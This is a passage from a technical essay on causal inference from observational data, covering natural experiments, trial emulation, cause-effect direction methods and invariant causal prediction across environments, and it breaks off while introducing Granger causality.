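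These proofs assume data on all the measured variables together. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) show that completeness fails when the data are split into datasets that each cover only some of the variables. In their example, X affects W, Z affects T, and a hidden cause links X and Z. One dataset covers X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. No dataset contains both W and T, yet the three together determine how often each pair of values of W and T occurs. The do-calculus cannot derive this result because doing so requires solving simultaneous equations. Much of the world's data is split in this way, so a very capable reasoner might find answers in it that the standard rules miss.

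### Where the diagram comes from

Shpitser and Pearl assume that a human expert provides the diagram or that researchers infer it from experiments. Pearl calls this the basic limitation of his methods, since observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in the diagram. Some of these assumptions have testable consequences, because each missing arrow may imply an independence that the data could contradict. But diagrams in the same Markov equivalence class imply the same independences, so independence tests cannot distinguish between them.

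An analyst who knows only the class can still calculate some effects. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, start from the output of FCI, the algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. Their method calculates an effect if every diagram in the class gives the same formula for it, and they prove that it finds every such effect. In the car example, FCI rules out hidden confounding between failure to start and lateness, so the effect of a failed start is the share of drivers who are late when their cars don't start. With the coin data, the effect of X on Z is not identifiable, because the chain and the fork imply different effects. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) extends the approach to data that include only certain kinds of cases, such as patients ill enough to go to hospital.

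### Borrowing someone else's coin flip

A missing arrow in a causal diagram is easiest to defend when we know how people came to be treated. In a natural experiment, circumstances assign a treatment nearly at random without the researcher intervening, so the data are still passive observations.

In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), the physician John Snow compared the customers of two companies that piped water into the same streets of south London. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew on the dirty stretch of the Thames. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, 1,263 people died in the 40,046 houses that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, and 98 in the 26,107 that Lambeth supplied. Southwark and Vauxhall's death rate per house was more than eight times Lambeth's. Neighbours often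 had different suppliers, frequently because a landlord had chosen one years before. Snow could compare the customers' streets and occupations but not everything about them, so he had to assume that they did not differ in any other way that mattered for cholera.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff set by a rule. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009), Carpenter and Dobkin compared Americans just under 21, the legal drinking age, with those just over it, who should otherwise be almost the same. At 21, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21% and the death rate by 9%, mostly from car crashes, alcohol-related causes and suicide. The untestable assumption is that the death rate would have changed smoothly at 21 if the law had not treated the two groups differently. Researchers can check whether other measured factors also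 jump at 21, but not whether unmeasured ones do. The result applies only to people of about that age.

Often chance affects the treatment without fully deciding it. An instrumental variable is one that changes the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted young men by a lottery over birthdays. Angrist (1990), in *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery*, used the lottery to study what military service did to later earnings. Among white men born in 1950, a draft-eligible number raised the chance of serving by about 0.159 and lowered average earnings in 1981 by about $436. If the number affected earnings only through service, the whole $436 must come from the extra 15.9% who served:

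effect of service = −$436 / 0.159 ≈ −$2,740 a year.

The lottery assigned numbers at random, so they were unrelated to the men's backgrounds, but they may have affected pay in ways other than through military service. Some men whose numbers made them likely to be called up stayed in college to avoid the draft, and if the extra education raised their pay, the ratio understates the loss in pay from serving.

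Interpreting the ratio also requires an assumption about how effects vary between people. If service changed every man's earnings by the same amount, the ratio is that amount. If effects vary but no one served because his number was safe, the ratio is the average effect among men who served only because of their number. Pearl notes that without any such assumption, an instrument gives only bounds on the effect for everyone.

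Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as instruments, since each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so raising HDL looked like a promising treatment. Voight and colleagues, in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (2012), studied a variant that raises HDL. If HDL protected the heart as much as the correlation suggested, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack, but their odds were almost the same as other people's (an odds ratio of 0.99). Later that year, a trial of more than 15,000 patients found that dalcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL by about 30%, did not reduce heart attacks either. Mendelian randomisation relies on the untestable assumption that the variant affects the outcome only through the thing being studied. Many genes have several effects, so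 researchers often compare several variants that work in different ways, but all of them could bias the estimate in the same direction.

### How often do the answers match?

Experiments can show how well these assumptions hold in practice, at least for back-door adjustment. Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* reports on 32 drug trials that the RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to reproduce from insurance records. For each trial, the team registered a protocol that copied its patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed, then matched treated and comparison patients on more than 100 characteristics. The correlation between the estimates and the trial results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. These numbers probably overstate how well adjustment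 works, because the team chose trials whose main confounders the records measured, and divided them into close and less close imitations only afterwards.

Estimates from insurance records can differ from a trial's result even after adjustment. In SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio (the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the drug divided by the rate without it) was 1.00, meaning no effect. In the insurance records, the raw ratio was 0.65, and adjustment moved it only to 0.81, about halfway to the trial's result. Insurance records contain no placebo group, so the researchers used patients on another drug for comparison. They warned in the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) that when a new drug is expensive and the old one cheap, the records measure differences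 in patients' social and economic position too poorly to adjust for them.

Predicting the results of trials that have not yet reported is a harder test, because analysts can't adjust their methods to match a known answer. The webinar covered seven such predictions, and six of the trials now have results. Four predictions differed from the trial result by no more than chance would explain, and two differed by more. For SOUL, a trial of oral semaglutide, the predicted ratio was 0.85 and the result was 0.86, although the records gave 0.54 before adjustment. The two misses were GRADE, another diabetes trial, and COBRRA-VTE, which compared two blood thinners. For GRADE, the prediction was 1.01 and the result was 0.79. For COBRRA-VTE, the analysis correctly predicted which drug was better, but it gave a ratio of 0.67 and the trial found about 0.45, even though the team rated its imitation of the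 trial as close.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, covering 106 pairs of a trial and an observational study designed to imitate it. On average the paired estimates agreed, with a ratio of 0.97. But the correlation was only 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 closest imitations, and in 17% of pairs one estimate was more than about 1.4 times the other. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a ratio near 1 does little to show that any single study is accurate. Earlier observational studies, most of which were not designed to imitate a trial, agreed less closely with trials. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pooled 29 reviews and found a median ratio of 0.92, with "extreme" differences in 43.2% of comparisons.

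A trial and an analysis of insurance records can disagree even when adjustment has worked. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a reanalysis of the RCT-DUPLICATE results, traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: treatment began in hospital, where insurance records don't show it; patients had to stop an existing medicine on entering the trial; or the drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking such drugs too early. In these cases the trial and the records measure different effects. But Wang and Schneeweiss caution that the effects of these design differences are hard to separate from chance and leftover confounding.

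Online advertising removes much of that ambiguity, because the experiment and the passive data can come from the same platform and measure the same outcomes. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined 15 large experiments at Facebook and found that observational methods often failed to reproduce the results. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) repeated the test on 663 experiments, using deep learning and more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes near the point of purchase, the median increase from advertising was 5% in the experiments and 24% by the better of the two observational methods. For early steps such as viewing a page, the figures were 29% and 83%. Facebook's own system chooses who sees an advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond, and even thousands of variables did not capture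 that choice. Patients given different drugs for the same disease are usually more alike than users who do and do not see an advertisement, which may be why the medical comparisons matched experiments more closely.

Old experiments can also help correct new observational studies. The RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes reproducing a finished trial from records, measuring the gap between the trial's result and the records' result, and adjusting for a similar gap when applying the same records and methods to a question that no trial has answered. In one test, they used the gap for a blood thinner after hip replacement to adjust the estimate of its effect after knee replacement. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy slides call the assumption that the two gaps are similar "untestable". The assumption is more plausible when the new question involves a different joint than when it involves a different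 disease.

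## Can statistical asymmetry or simplicity show which way causation runs?

A weather station's altitude affects its average temperature, and not the other way round. Suppose an analyst has both numbers for thousands of stations but doesn't know what they measure. Independence tests can't show which variable is the cause, because the two directions are Markov equivalent and there is no third variable to hold constant. But those tests detect only whether variables depend on each other, not the shape of the dependence. Some researchers try to infer direction from that shape, which requires assuming something about the form of the mechanism. Most also assume that neither feedback nor a hidden common cause links the two variables.

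### Straight lines

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, show why a linear model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise gives no clue. Let X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = X + E,

where the noise E has the same distribution as X and is independent of it. The same cloud of points also fits

X = 0.5Y + E′,

where E′ is Gaussian with variance 0.5 and independent of Y. Setting X to 3 raises the average of Y from 0 to 3 in the first model and does nothing to Y in the second.

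The two models tie only if X and E have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The second model requires its noise term, E′, to be independent of Y. Since Y = X + E and E′ = 0.5(X − E), the sum of X and E must be independent of their difference. When X and E are independent and have equal variances, their sum and difference are always uncorrelated, but they are independent only if X and E are both Gaussian.

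Suppose instead that X and E are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Predicting Y from X leaves an error between −1 and 1, whatever the value of X. Predicting X from Y leaves errors that depend on Y:

| Y | Possible values of X | Error, X − 0.5Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

If X causes Y linearly and the noise is non-Gaussian, only the direction from X to Y fits a straight line plus independent noise. In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) turned this into a method called LiNGAM. It can recover the whole causal diagram, including arrows whose direction conditional independences don't determine, if every effect is linear, every noise term is non-Gaussian and there are no hidden confounders.

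However, the uniform data also fit a model in which Y causes X:

X = 0.5Y + (1 − 0.5|Y|)U,

where U is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y. This model reproduces every frequency exactly. LiNGAM excludes it by assumption, because its noise shrinks as Y moves away from zero. Mooij and colleagues describe a way to build such a reverse model for practically any pair of continuous variables, which is to let the noise be X's percentile among cases with the same Y.

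### Curves

Curved relationships can show which way causation runs even when the noise is Gaussian. In *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008) assume that Y = f(X) + E, where f can be any function and E is independent of X. If Y = X² + E and the noise is small, Y scatters by the same amount around the curve at every X. In the other direction, a Y near 4 means that X is near 2 or −2, while a Y near 0 means that X is near 0, so X can't be a function of Y plus independent noise.

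The analyst fits a curve predicting each variable from the other, then picks the direction whose errors depend less on the input. Mooij and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure finds the right direction as the sample grows, provided that an additive-noise model fits only in the causal direction.

If that proviso fails, more data can make the wrong answer look more certain. For example, if the model with shrinking noise were true, the procedure would get the direction wrong, because additive noise fits only the reverse direction. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports that RESIT, an additive-noise method, scored 100% on two simulated datasets with additive noise. On two others, where the size of the noise varied with the cause, it scored 3% and 5%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

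### Leaks in simulated data

Researchers often test these methods on simulated data because they then know the true diagram. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that in the usual simulations, the variables' variances often reveal their causal order. Consider a chain of four variables in which each equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. Their variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. In the simulations that Reisach and colleagues examined, variance increased from cause to effect along more than 94% of causal paths on average.

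One simple program sorts variables by variance and then predicts each one from those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms for finding whole diagrams. When every variable was rescaled to the same variance, NOTEARS and GOLEM failed to recover the true diagram or even its Markov equivalence class.

The variance of real data depends on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000. In a real dataset on proteins, sorting by variance agreed with the causal order only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tests in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) rescale both variables by default. But rescaling doesn't remove every clue to the causal order, since the correlations between neighbours in the chain above still rise along it, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87.

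### Results on real pairs

Mooij and colleagues also collected real pairs of variables whose causal direction experts know, such as altitude and temperature. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes the collection, now called the Tübingen pairs, as the only widely accepted real dataset for this problem. The original additive-noise method got 63% of the pairs right, give or take 10 points. Because Mooij and colleagues had compared 37 methods, they estimated that they would need about four times as much data for even 65% accuracy to be statistically significant.

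Recent methods do somewhat better. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, compared methods on 102 of the pairs. A standard version of LiNGAM scored 49%, no better than a coin flip. FoundCause, a neural network trained only on simulated data, scored 76.5%, or 68.4% when pairs from the same source counted for less. SLOPPY, a specialised method, scored 69.8% on the weighted measure. Two versions of an additive-noise test in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) scored 66.3% and 54.1% on 98 pairs.

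Some of this success may come from quirks of the collection. According to *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026), more of the collection's causes than its effects are discrete, meaning that they take only certain values, as a count does. A score that looks at each variable separately, ignoring how the two are related, reaches 73%, where chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%.

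The test is also easier than most real problems because one variable in each pair is known to cause the other. Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15% of the variables in 14 other datasets and tried to find which remaining pairs shared a hidden cause. FoundCause scored only 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, and FCI scored 0.064.

### A source and a machine

Why should the true direction have the simpler form? Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, compare a cause to a source that emits values and a mechanism to a machine that turns them into effects. If nothing links the design of the source to the design of the machine, knowing one shouldn't help anyone describe the other. They measure descriptions by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their postulate is that the shortest description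 of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the source and the machine:

K(P(cause, effect)) = K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)),

up to a constant.

One of their examples has a switch X and a meter Y. To add numbers, suppose the switch is on half the time, and the readings form a bell curve centered on 20 when it is on and on 10 when it is off, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the switch affects the meter, the source is a fair coin and the machine just shifts a bell curve.

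If the meter affects the switch, the source must produce readings with two humps, at 10 and 20, and the machine must turn the switch on with probability 0.5 at a reading of 15 and 0.92 at 16. These probabilities depend on the position and width of the humps, so the source and machine would have to be tuned to each other. If the probability reached 0.5 at 18 instead of 15, the readings with the switch on would no longer form a bell curve. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore reject this direction.

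A preference for short descriptions is not enough to reach that conclusion. Someone describing the reverse model could write down the positions and width of the humps once, then add a short instruction for calculating the machine from them, making the whole description barely longer than that of the forward model. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that, in general, when the description of one variable can draw on the description of the other, both directions have the same total length up to a constant, so length identifies only the Markov equivalence class. The choice of direction comes from the further assumption that source and machine are independent.

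No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical methods use substitutes. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) used the file compressor bz2. The method sorts the values of Y by X, compresses the differences between neighbouring values, repeats this with X and Y swapped, and chooses a direction by comparing the compressed sizes. The idea is that if Y is a smooth function of X plus noise, sorting by X should make Y easier to compress.

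This scored 74.7% on 102 Tübingen pairs, with the usual weights. On 100 of them it scored 76.0% and SLOPE, a purpose-built method, scored 77.2%, a difference too small to show which is better. SLOPE's published figure was 82.4%, and Stienstra nearly reproduced it by leaving out the pairs on which SLOPE gave no verdict.

But the compressor may often succeed for reasons unrelated to causal direction. On simulated categories, it scored 100% when each cause always produced the same effect and several causes shared an effect, and 0% when one cause could produce any of several effects at random. Stienstra concludes that the compressor detects which variable is easier to determine from the other, which need not be the effect.

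### What the prior has to supply

Bayes' law shows what data can contribute to a choice between two causal models:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second. If two models give identical probabilities to all possible data, the ratio is always 1, as it is for the uniform example and its reverse model with shrinking noise. An analyst who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of X causing Y will therefore still have those odds after ten billion observations.

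LiNGAM still needs data to identify the distribution. Suppose the two directions are equally likely at first. The prior assigns a 1 in 10 chance to a straight line with uniform noise if X causes Y, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance to noise that shrinks in exactly the way needed to produce the same distribution if Y causes X. Once the data have ruled out all other distributions, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that X causes Y, and that preference comes entirely from the prior.

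A simplicity prior makes this systematic by halving a model's prior probability for each extra bit in its description, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. One argument for such a prior is that there are infinitely many possible mechanisms but only a limited number of short descriptions. Since probabilities must add up to one, any prior has to make most long descriptions very improbable. But this doesn't show that a particular short description is more probable than a particular long one. The argument from tuning is more specific, because the reverse model requires a coincidence that the forward model does not.

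In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject appeals to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They object that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They discuss a defence by Sterkenburg, who argues that preferring simple hypotheses helps people learn from data even if the truth isn't simple. But this defence can't settle which way causation runs when both directions predict passively observed data equally well.

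Dominitz and Manski give the example of assuming that missing data are missing at random, which is very simple but often not believable. For the hospital records of the harmful drug, the false story, in which doctors prescribed at random, is simpler in that it needs no hidden variable. But simplicity is a vague standard. If we instead count the digits needed to write down each story's probabilities, the true story is simpler, though only because its inventors chose round numbers.

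They also ask why a scientist should choose just one hypothesis instead of making predictions under every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence.

I think the best reply is to give up Occam's razor as a general principle and defend the narrower claim that a cause is rarely tuned to the mechanism that produces its effect. Researchers can test this claim on pairs of variables whose causal direction they already know. Accuracies of around 70% to 75% give it some support, even if quirks of the benchmark explain part of them. Kolmogorov complexity also makes "simple" more precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. That length depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

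Enough data would normally outweigh that shift, but no amount can when the likelihood ratio is 1. The objection about vagueness therefore still applies wherever the descriptions differ by only a few bits. The claim about tuning also fails for tuned systems, such as a thermostat or a treatment that doctors have adjusted to their patients. Even 75% accuracy means odds of only 3 to 1. Those odds could help a researcher decide which experiment to run first, but they would be a poor reason to make a drug compulsory.

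## Can differences between environments stand in for experiments?

Methods that infer causal direction from curves or noise usually assume that all the data come from one unchanging population. But hospital records, for example, come from different countries and decades, and some of the mechanisms behind them differ. An environment is a setting, period or population in which some mechanisms differ from those elsewhere. Comparing environments can reveal some of what an experiment would, even if no researcher set any variable.

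### Which relationships survive a change

The comparison relies on an assumption that also underlies the do-operator: the mechanism that produces an outcome from its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. Other relationships generally shift. Suppose that X causes Y and Y causes Z:

Y = X + noise

Z = Y + noise

The noise terms are all independent, and X and the noise in Y each have variance 1. The slope of Y on Z is their covariance divided by the variance of Z. If the noise in Z also has variance 1, the slope is 2/3. If the variance of that noise rises to 4, the variance of Z rises from 3 to 6 and the slope falls to 1/3. The slope of Y on X stays at 1.

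If the mechanism for Y has not changed, this shift rules out Z as a direct cause of Y. It doesn't show that X is a direct cause, because the same numbers would appear if Y caused both X and Z. Suppose that in a third environment the variance of X is 4 and the noise in Z is back at 1.

| Predictors of Y | Baseline | Noisier Z | More varied X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (variance of Y) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
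| X (slope) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z (slope) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| X and Z (slopes) | 1/2, 1/2 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Only the regression on X alone is the same in all three environments.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method, which works as follows.

1. Take every subset of the possible predictors, including the empty set. For each one, test whether the regression of the outcome on that subset has the same coefficients and the same leftover variance in every environment.
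2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at, say, the 5% level.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset kept.

With all three environments above, only the subset {X} remains, so the method reports X. With only the baseline environment and the one with noisier Z, the empty set remains too. It shares no variables with {X}, so the method reports no variables.

If the outcome's mechanism is the same everywhere and there are no hidden confounders, then with probability at least 95%, every reported variable is a direct cause. A valid test keeps the set of true direct causes at least 95% of the time, and when it does, any variable that appears in every kept subset must be a direct cause. The guarantee doesn't require faithfulness, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed between environments. But the method may miss true causes, and with only one environment it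 reports nothing, because every subset counts as stable.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that if the environments vary enough, the stable subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its direct or indirect effects. A stable subset can therefore include irrelevant variables, but the smallest one contains only the direct causes.

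### The yeast test

Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment was 160 samples of normal yeast, and the other was 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. When predicting the effects of a gene, they held back the strain that lacked it, then used that strain to check the prediction. They counted an effect on another gene as real if the deletion pushed that gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its usual distribution.

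Invariant causal prediction made eight checkable predictions, and six (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. None of the rival methods got more than two of its top eight right. With a looser cutoff for how well the model had to fit, invariant causal prediction got 9 of 21 right.

*Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter standard, which only about 0.1% of gene pairs met. The method's top four predictions all met it, as did seven of its top 20. But in three of the top four pairs, the two genes are neighbours or nearly so, judging by yeast gene names, which number the genes along each chromosome. Deleting a gene can disturb the DNA next to it, so some of these successes may not reflect one gene's activity affecting another's.

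Because the deletions were also experiments, the test shows that past interventions on some genes can help predict the effects of new interventions on others. It is weaker evidence about differences that arise without intervention.

### Where the method breaks

If an environment changes the outcome's own mechanism, the true causes usually fail the stability test. Other subsets usually fail too, so the method returns no causes. But a coincidence can make it return a false cause. Suppose Y actually causes X, and three things change together in the third environment: the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, the slope of X on Y rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the variance of the noise in X rises from 0.5 to 0.8. These changes reproduce every number in the table, so the method would wrongly identify X as a cause of Y.

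Hidden confounders also disturb the slopes. Let H be a hidden variable with variance 1, and let

X = H + noise

Y = X + H + noise.

The true effect of X on Y is 1, but the slope of Y on X is 1.5 when the noise in X has variance 1, and 1.2 when it has variance 4. Because the slope differs between these environments, the stability test wrongly rejects X as a cause of Y.

We can still calculate the effect by comparing the two environments. The variance of X rises from 2 to 5, and its covariance with Y rises from 3 to 6. H adds the same amount to the covariance in both environments, so its contribution cancels when we subtract one from the other. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance, 3/3, gives the correct effect of 1. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes backShift, a method that uses such differences to recover whole linear systems, including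 ones with hidden confounders. But the confounding has to stay the same across environments. If the variance of H had doubled instead, the variance of X would have risen from 2 to 3 and the covariance from 3 to 5, giving a false effect of 2.

Environments may also differ too little. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ and X₃ directly cause Y, while X₂ affects Y only through X₃. If the environments change X₁ and X₂ but never the mechanism from X₂ to X₃, then {X₁, X₂} is just as stable as {X₁, X₃}. Invariant causal prediction reports only X₁, which is correct but incomplete. Methods that look for a single stable set may choose {X₁, X₂}, and they made more false discoveries in simulations of this example.

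Even with suitable environments, the guarantee depends on how reliable the stability test is. Patel tried tests that allow relationships of any shape. Two natural designs, meant to reject a truly stable set 5% of the time, did so 49.3% and 100% of the time. The best design also rejected such a set more than 5% of the time.

Recent work has made the search faster and more accurate. Zhang and colleagues developed methods that avoid checking every subset of variables. They tested these methods on a laboratory light tunnel with 11 candidate variables, five of which were known causes of the outcome. Their method for finding the full set of causes had the best overall score as the number of environments grew towards ten. A more cautious version made fewer false discoveries but had a lower overall score. FAIR, a neural-network method, found none of the causes. As with the yeast, researchers had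 created the environments by intervening.

### Direction from many small groups

Data from many environments can show which variable causes the other, even when there are only two. Imagine a large number of towns. In half of them, each resident has X = 1 with probability 0.2, and in the other half with probability 0.8. In every town, Y copies X with probability 0.9. If an analyst pools the towns, X is 1 with probability 0.5 and Y matches X with probability 0.9, so X → Y and Y → X fit the pooled data equally well.

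Now suppose the analyst knows who lives in the same town. If Anna has X = 1, the chance that she has Y = 1 is 0.9, whatever her neighbour Ben's X is. The reverse prediction does depend on Ben. If Anna has Y = 1, the chance that she has X = 1 is 0.94 if Ben also has Y = 1, but 0.83 if he doesn't, because Ben's Y is a clue to which kind of town they live in. Knowing a neighbour's value of the same variable therefore helps to predict a person's cause from their effect, but not their effect from their cause.

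*Causal de Finetti* (2022) proves a general theorem about this pattern for exchangeable data, meaning data whose probability doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Bruno de Finetti showed that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if some hidden parameter were drawn first and every case then drawn independently given that parameter. The causal version also requires the independences seen with Anna and Ben. There are then two statistically independent hidden parameters, one for the distribution of the cause and one for the mechanism. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) notes that such data can identify a unique causal structure, which independent draws from a single distribution generally cannot.

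This gives a statistical form to the earlier idea that a cause is rarely tuned to its mechanism. It also makes the idea partly testable, because if the required independence holds in neither causal direction, at least one assumption must be wrong. But a cause and its mechanism can be tuned to each other, as with the thermostat. For example, doctors in towns with many cases of a disease may become better at treating it.

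### Learning stable features from raw data

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of candidate causes, but a photograph supplies only pixels. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn useful features and a predictor together. It chooses features Φ and a final predictor w to solve

minimise the average over environments e of R_e(w, Φ),

subject to w being the best predictor from Φ in every environment.

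R_e is the prediction error in environment e. The condition is meant to exclude features like a grassy background, which may help identify cows in one set of photographs but not in another.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the method in a model where some features have a fixed relationship with the label and others have a relationship that varies between environments. When the observations are a linear function of the features, the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. With fewer, it relies on features that vary. In the nonlinear case, a predictor can come close to satisfying the training objective and match the right one on almost all the training data, yet behave like an ordinary predictor in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the varying correlations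 reverse there, its accuracy can be almost zero.

The practical version has further problems, because it replaces the strict condition with a penalty that is easier to compute. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that this version can miss the intended invariance on very simple problems, even with unlimited data, and do worse than ordinary training. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) cites some success on a test with coloured digits, but also a careful comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no invariance method consistently beat ordinary training across several image tasks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports similar patterns on later benchmarks.

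Even if the method worked perfectly, the stable features it found might not be causes. When someone writes a 7, the choice of digit causes the strokes, yet the strokes reliably predict the digit. Nor can we conclude from a system's stable predictions that it has recovered the variables behind the raw data it learned from.

### Who labels the environments?

All of these methods require information about which cases belong to the same environment. *ZIN* (2022) shows why the pooled data cannot always supply it. In its example, two features agree with a label 75% and 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The data could be an equal mixture of two environments in which the first feature agrees 75% of the time in both, while the second agrees 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Or the second feature could agree 85% of the time in both environments, while the first agrees 80%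 of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both mixtures produce the same pooled frequencies, so no algorithm can determine from those frequencies which feature is stable.

Methods that try to infer the labels have this limit too. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) tested two of them, and both failed to find faithful labels and did worse than ordinary training.

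But real datasets often come with dates, places and sources, which can serve as labels. Peters and colleagues show that an analyst may even split data from a single population, provided the variable used for the split is not an effect of the outcome. They took records of 4,739 American pupils and separated those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college from those who lived further away. Of 8,192 possible subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the stability test. The analysis suggested that higher test scores raised the chance of getting a degree, and that having a father without a degree lowered it. This is closer to passive observation than the yeast test, but there was no experiment to check the answers against.

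Language models are another source of labels. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) describes different patient populations to language models, collects the correlations implied by the models' answers, and applies invariant causal prediction to them. These environments are only as informative as the models' answers about each population. Methods for finding stable relationships by training on text are less developed. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports that existing invariance methods were designed mainly for classifying images and tables, and had not been adapted to fine-tuning models that generate text.

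The world's data probably contain far more environments than any of these tests used. Having more environments makes it more likely that each cause varies somewhere, but also that the outcome's own mechanism changes. Over a century of heart-attack deaths, for instance, smoking and diet changed, but so did treatment and the way doctors recorded causes of death. Peters and colleagues suggest allowing for a few environments where the outcome's mechanism has changed, without knowing which ones, but the analyst still has to assume a limit on how many there are. Hospital records of when treatments changed could help set that limit, but the death rates alone could not.

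## Does knowing what came first reveal what caused what?

A cause cannot come after its effect, so knowing the order of events rules out every arrow from a later event to an earlier one. In the coin example, knowing that X came before Y leaves only the chain X → Y → Z. Markov equivalent diagrams differ only in the direction of some arrows, so a complete time order leaves just one diagram for any number of variables, if faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes.

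Much data consists of time series, repeated readings of the same variables, such as prices or temperatures. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) describes what these readings identify when effects are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the relationships stay the same over time. Given faithfulness and no hidden common causes, the readings identify every lagged effect, meaning an effect of one reading on a later one. They identify effects within a single time step only up to Markov equivalence, because readings from the same step have no time order. If the noise is non-Gaussian, a time-series version of LiNGAM can identify those effects too.

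### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger, drawing on work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, proposed a test based on time order. X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. The analyst fits two regressions, with q running from 1 to some maximum lag:

Y_t = Σ a_q Y_{t−q} + noise

Y_t = Σ a′_q Y_{t−q} + Σ b_q X_{t−q} + noise

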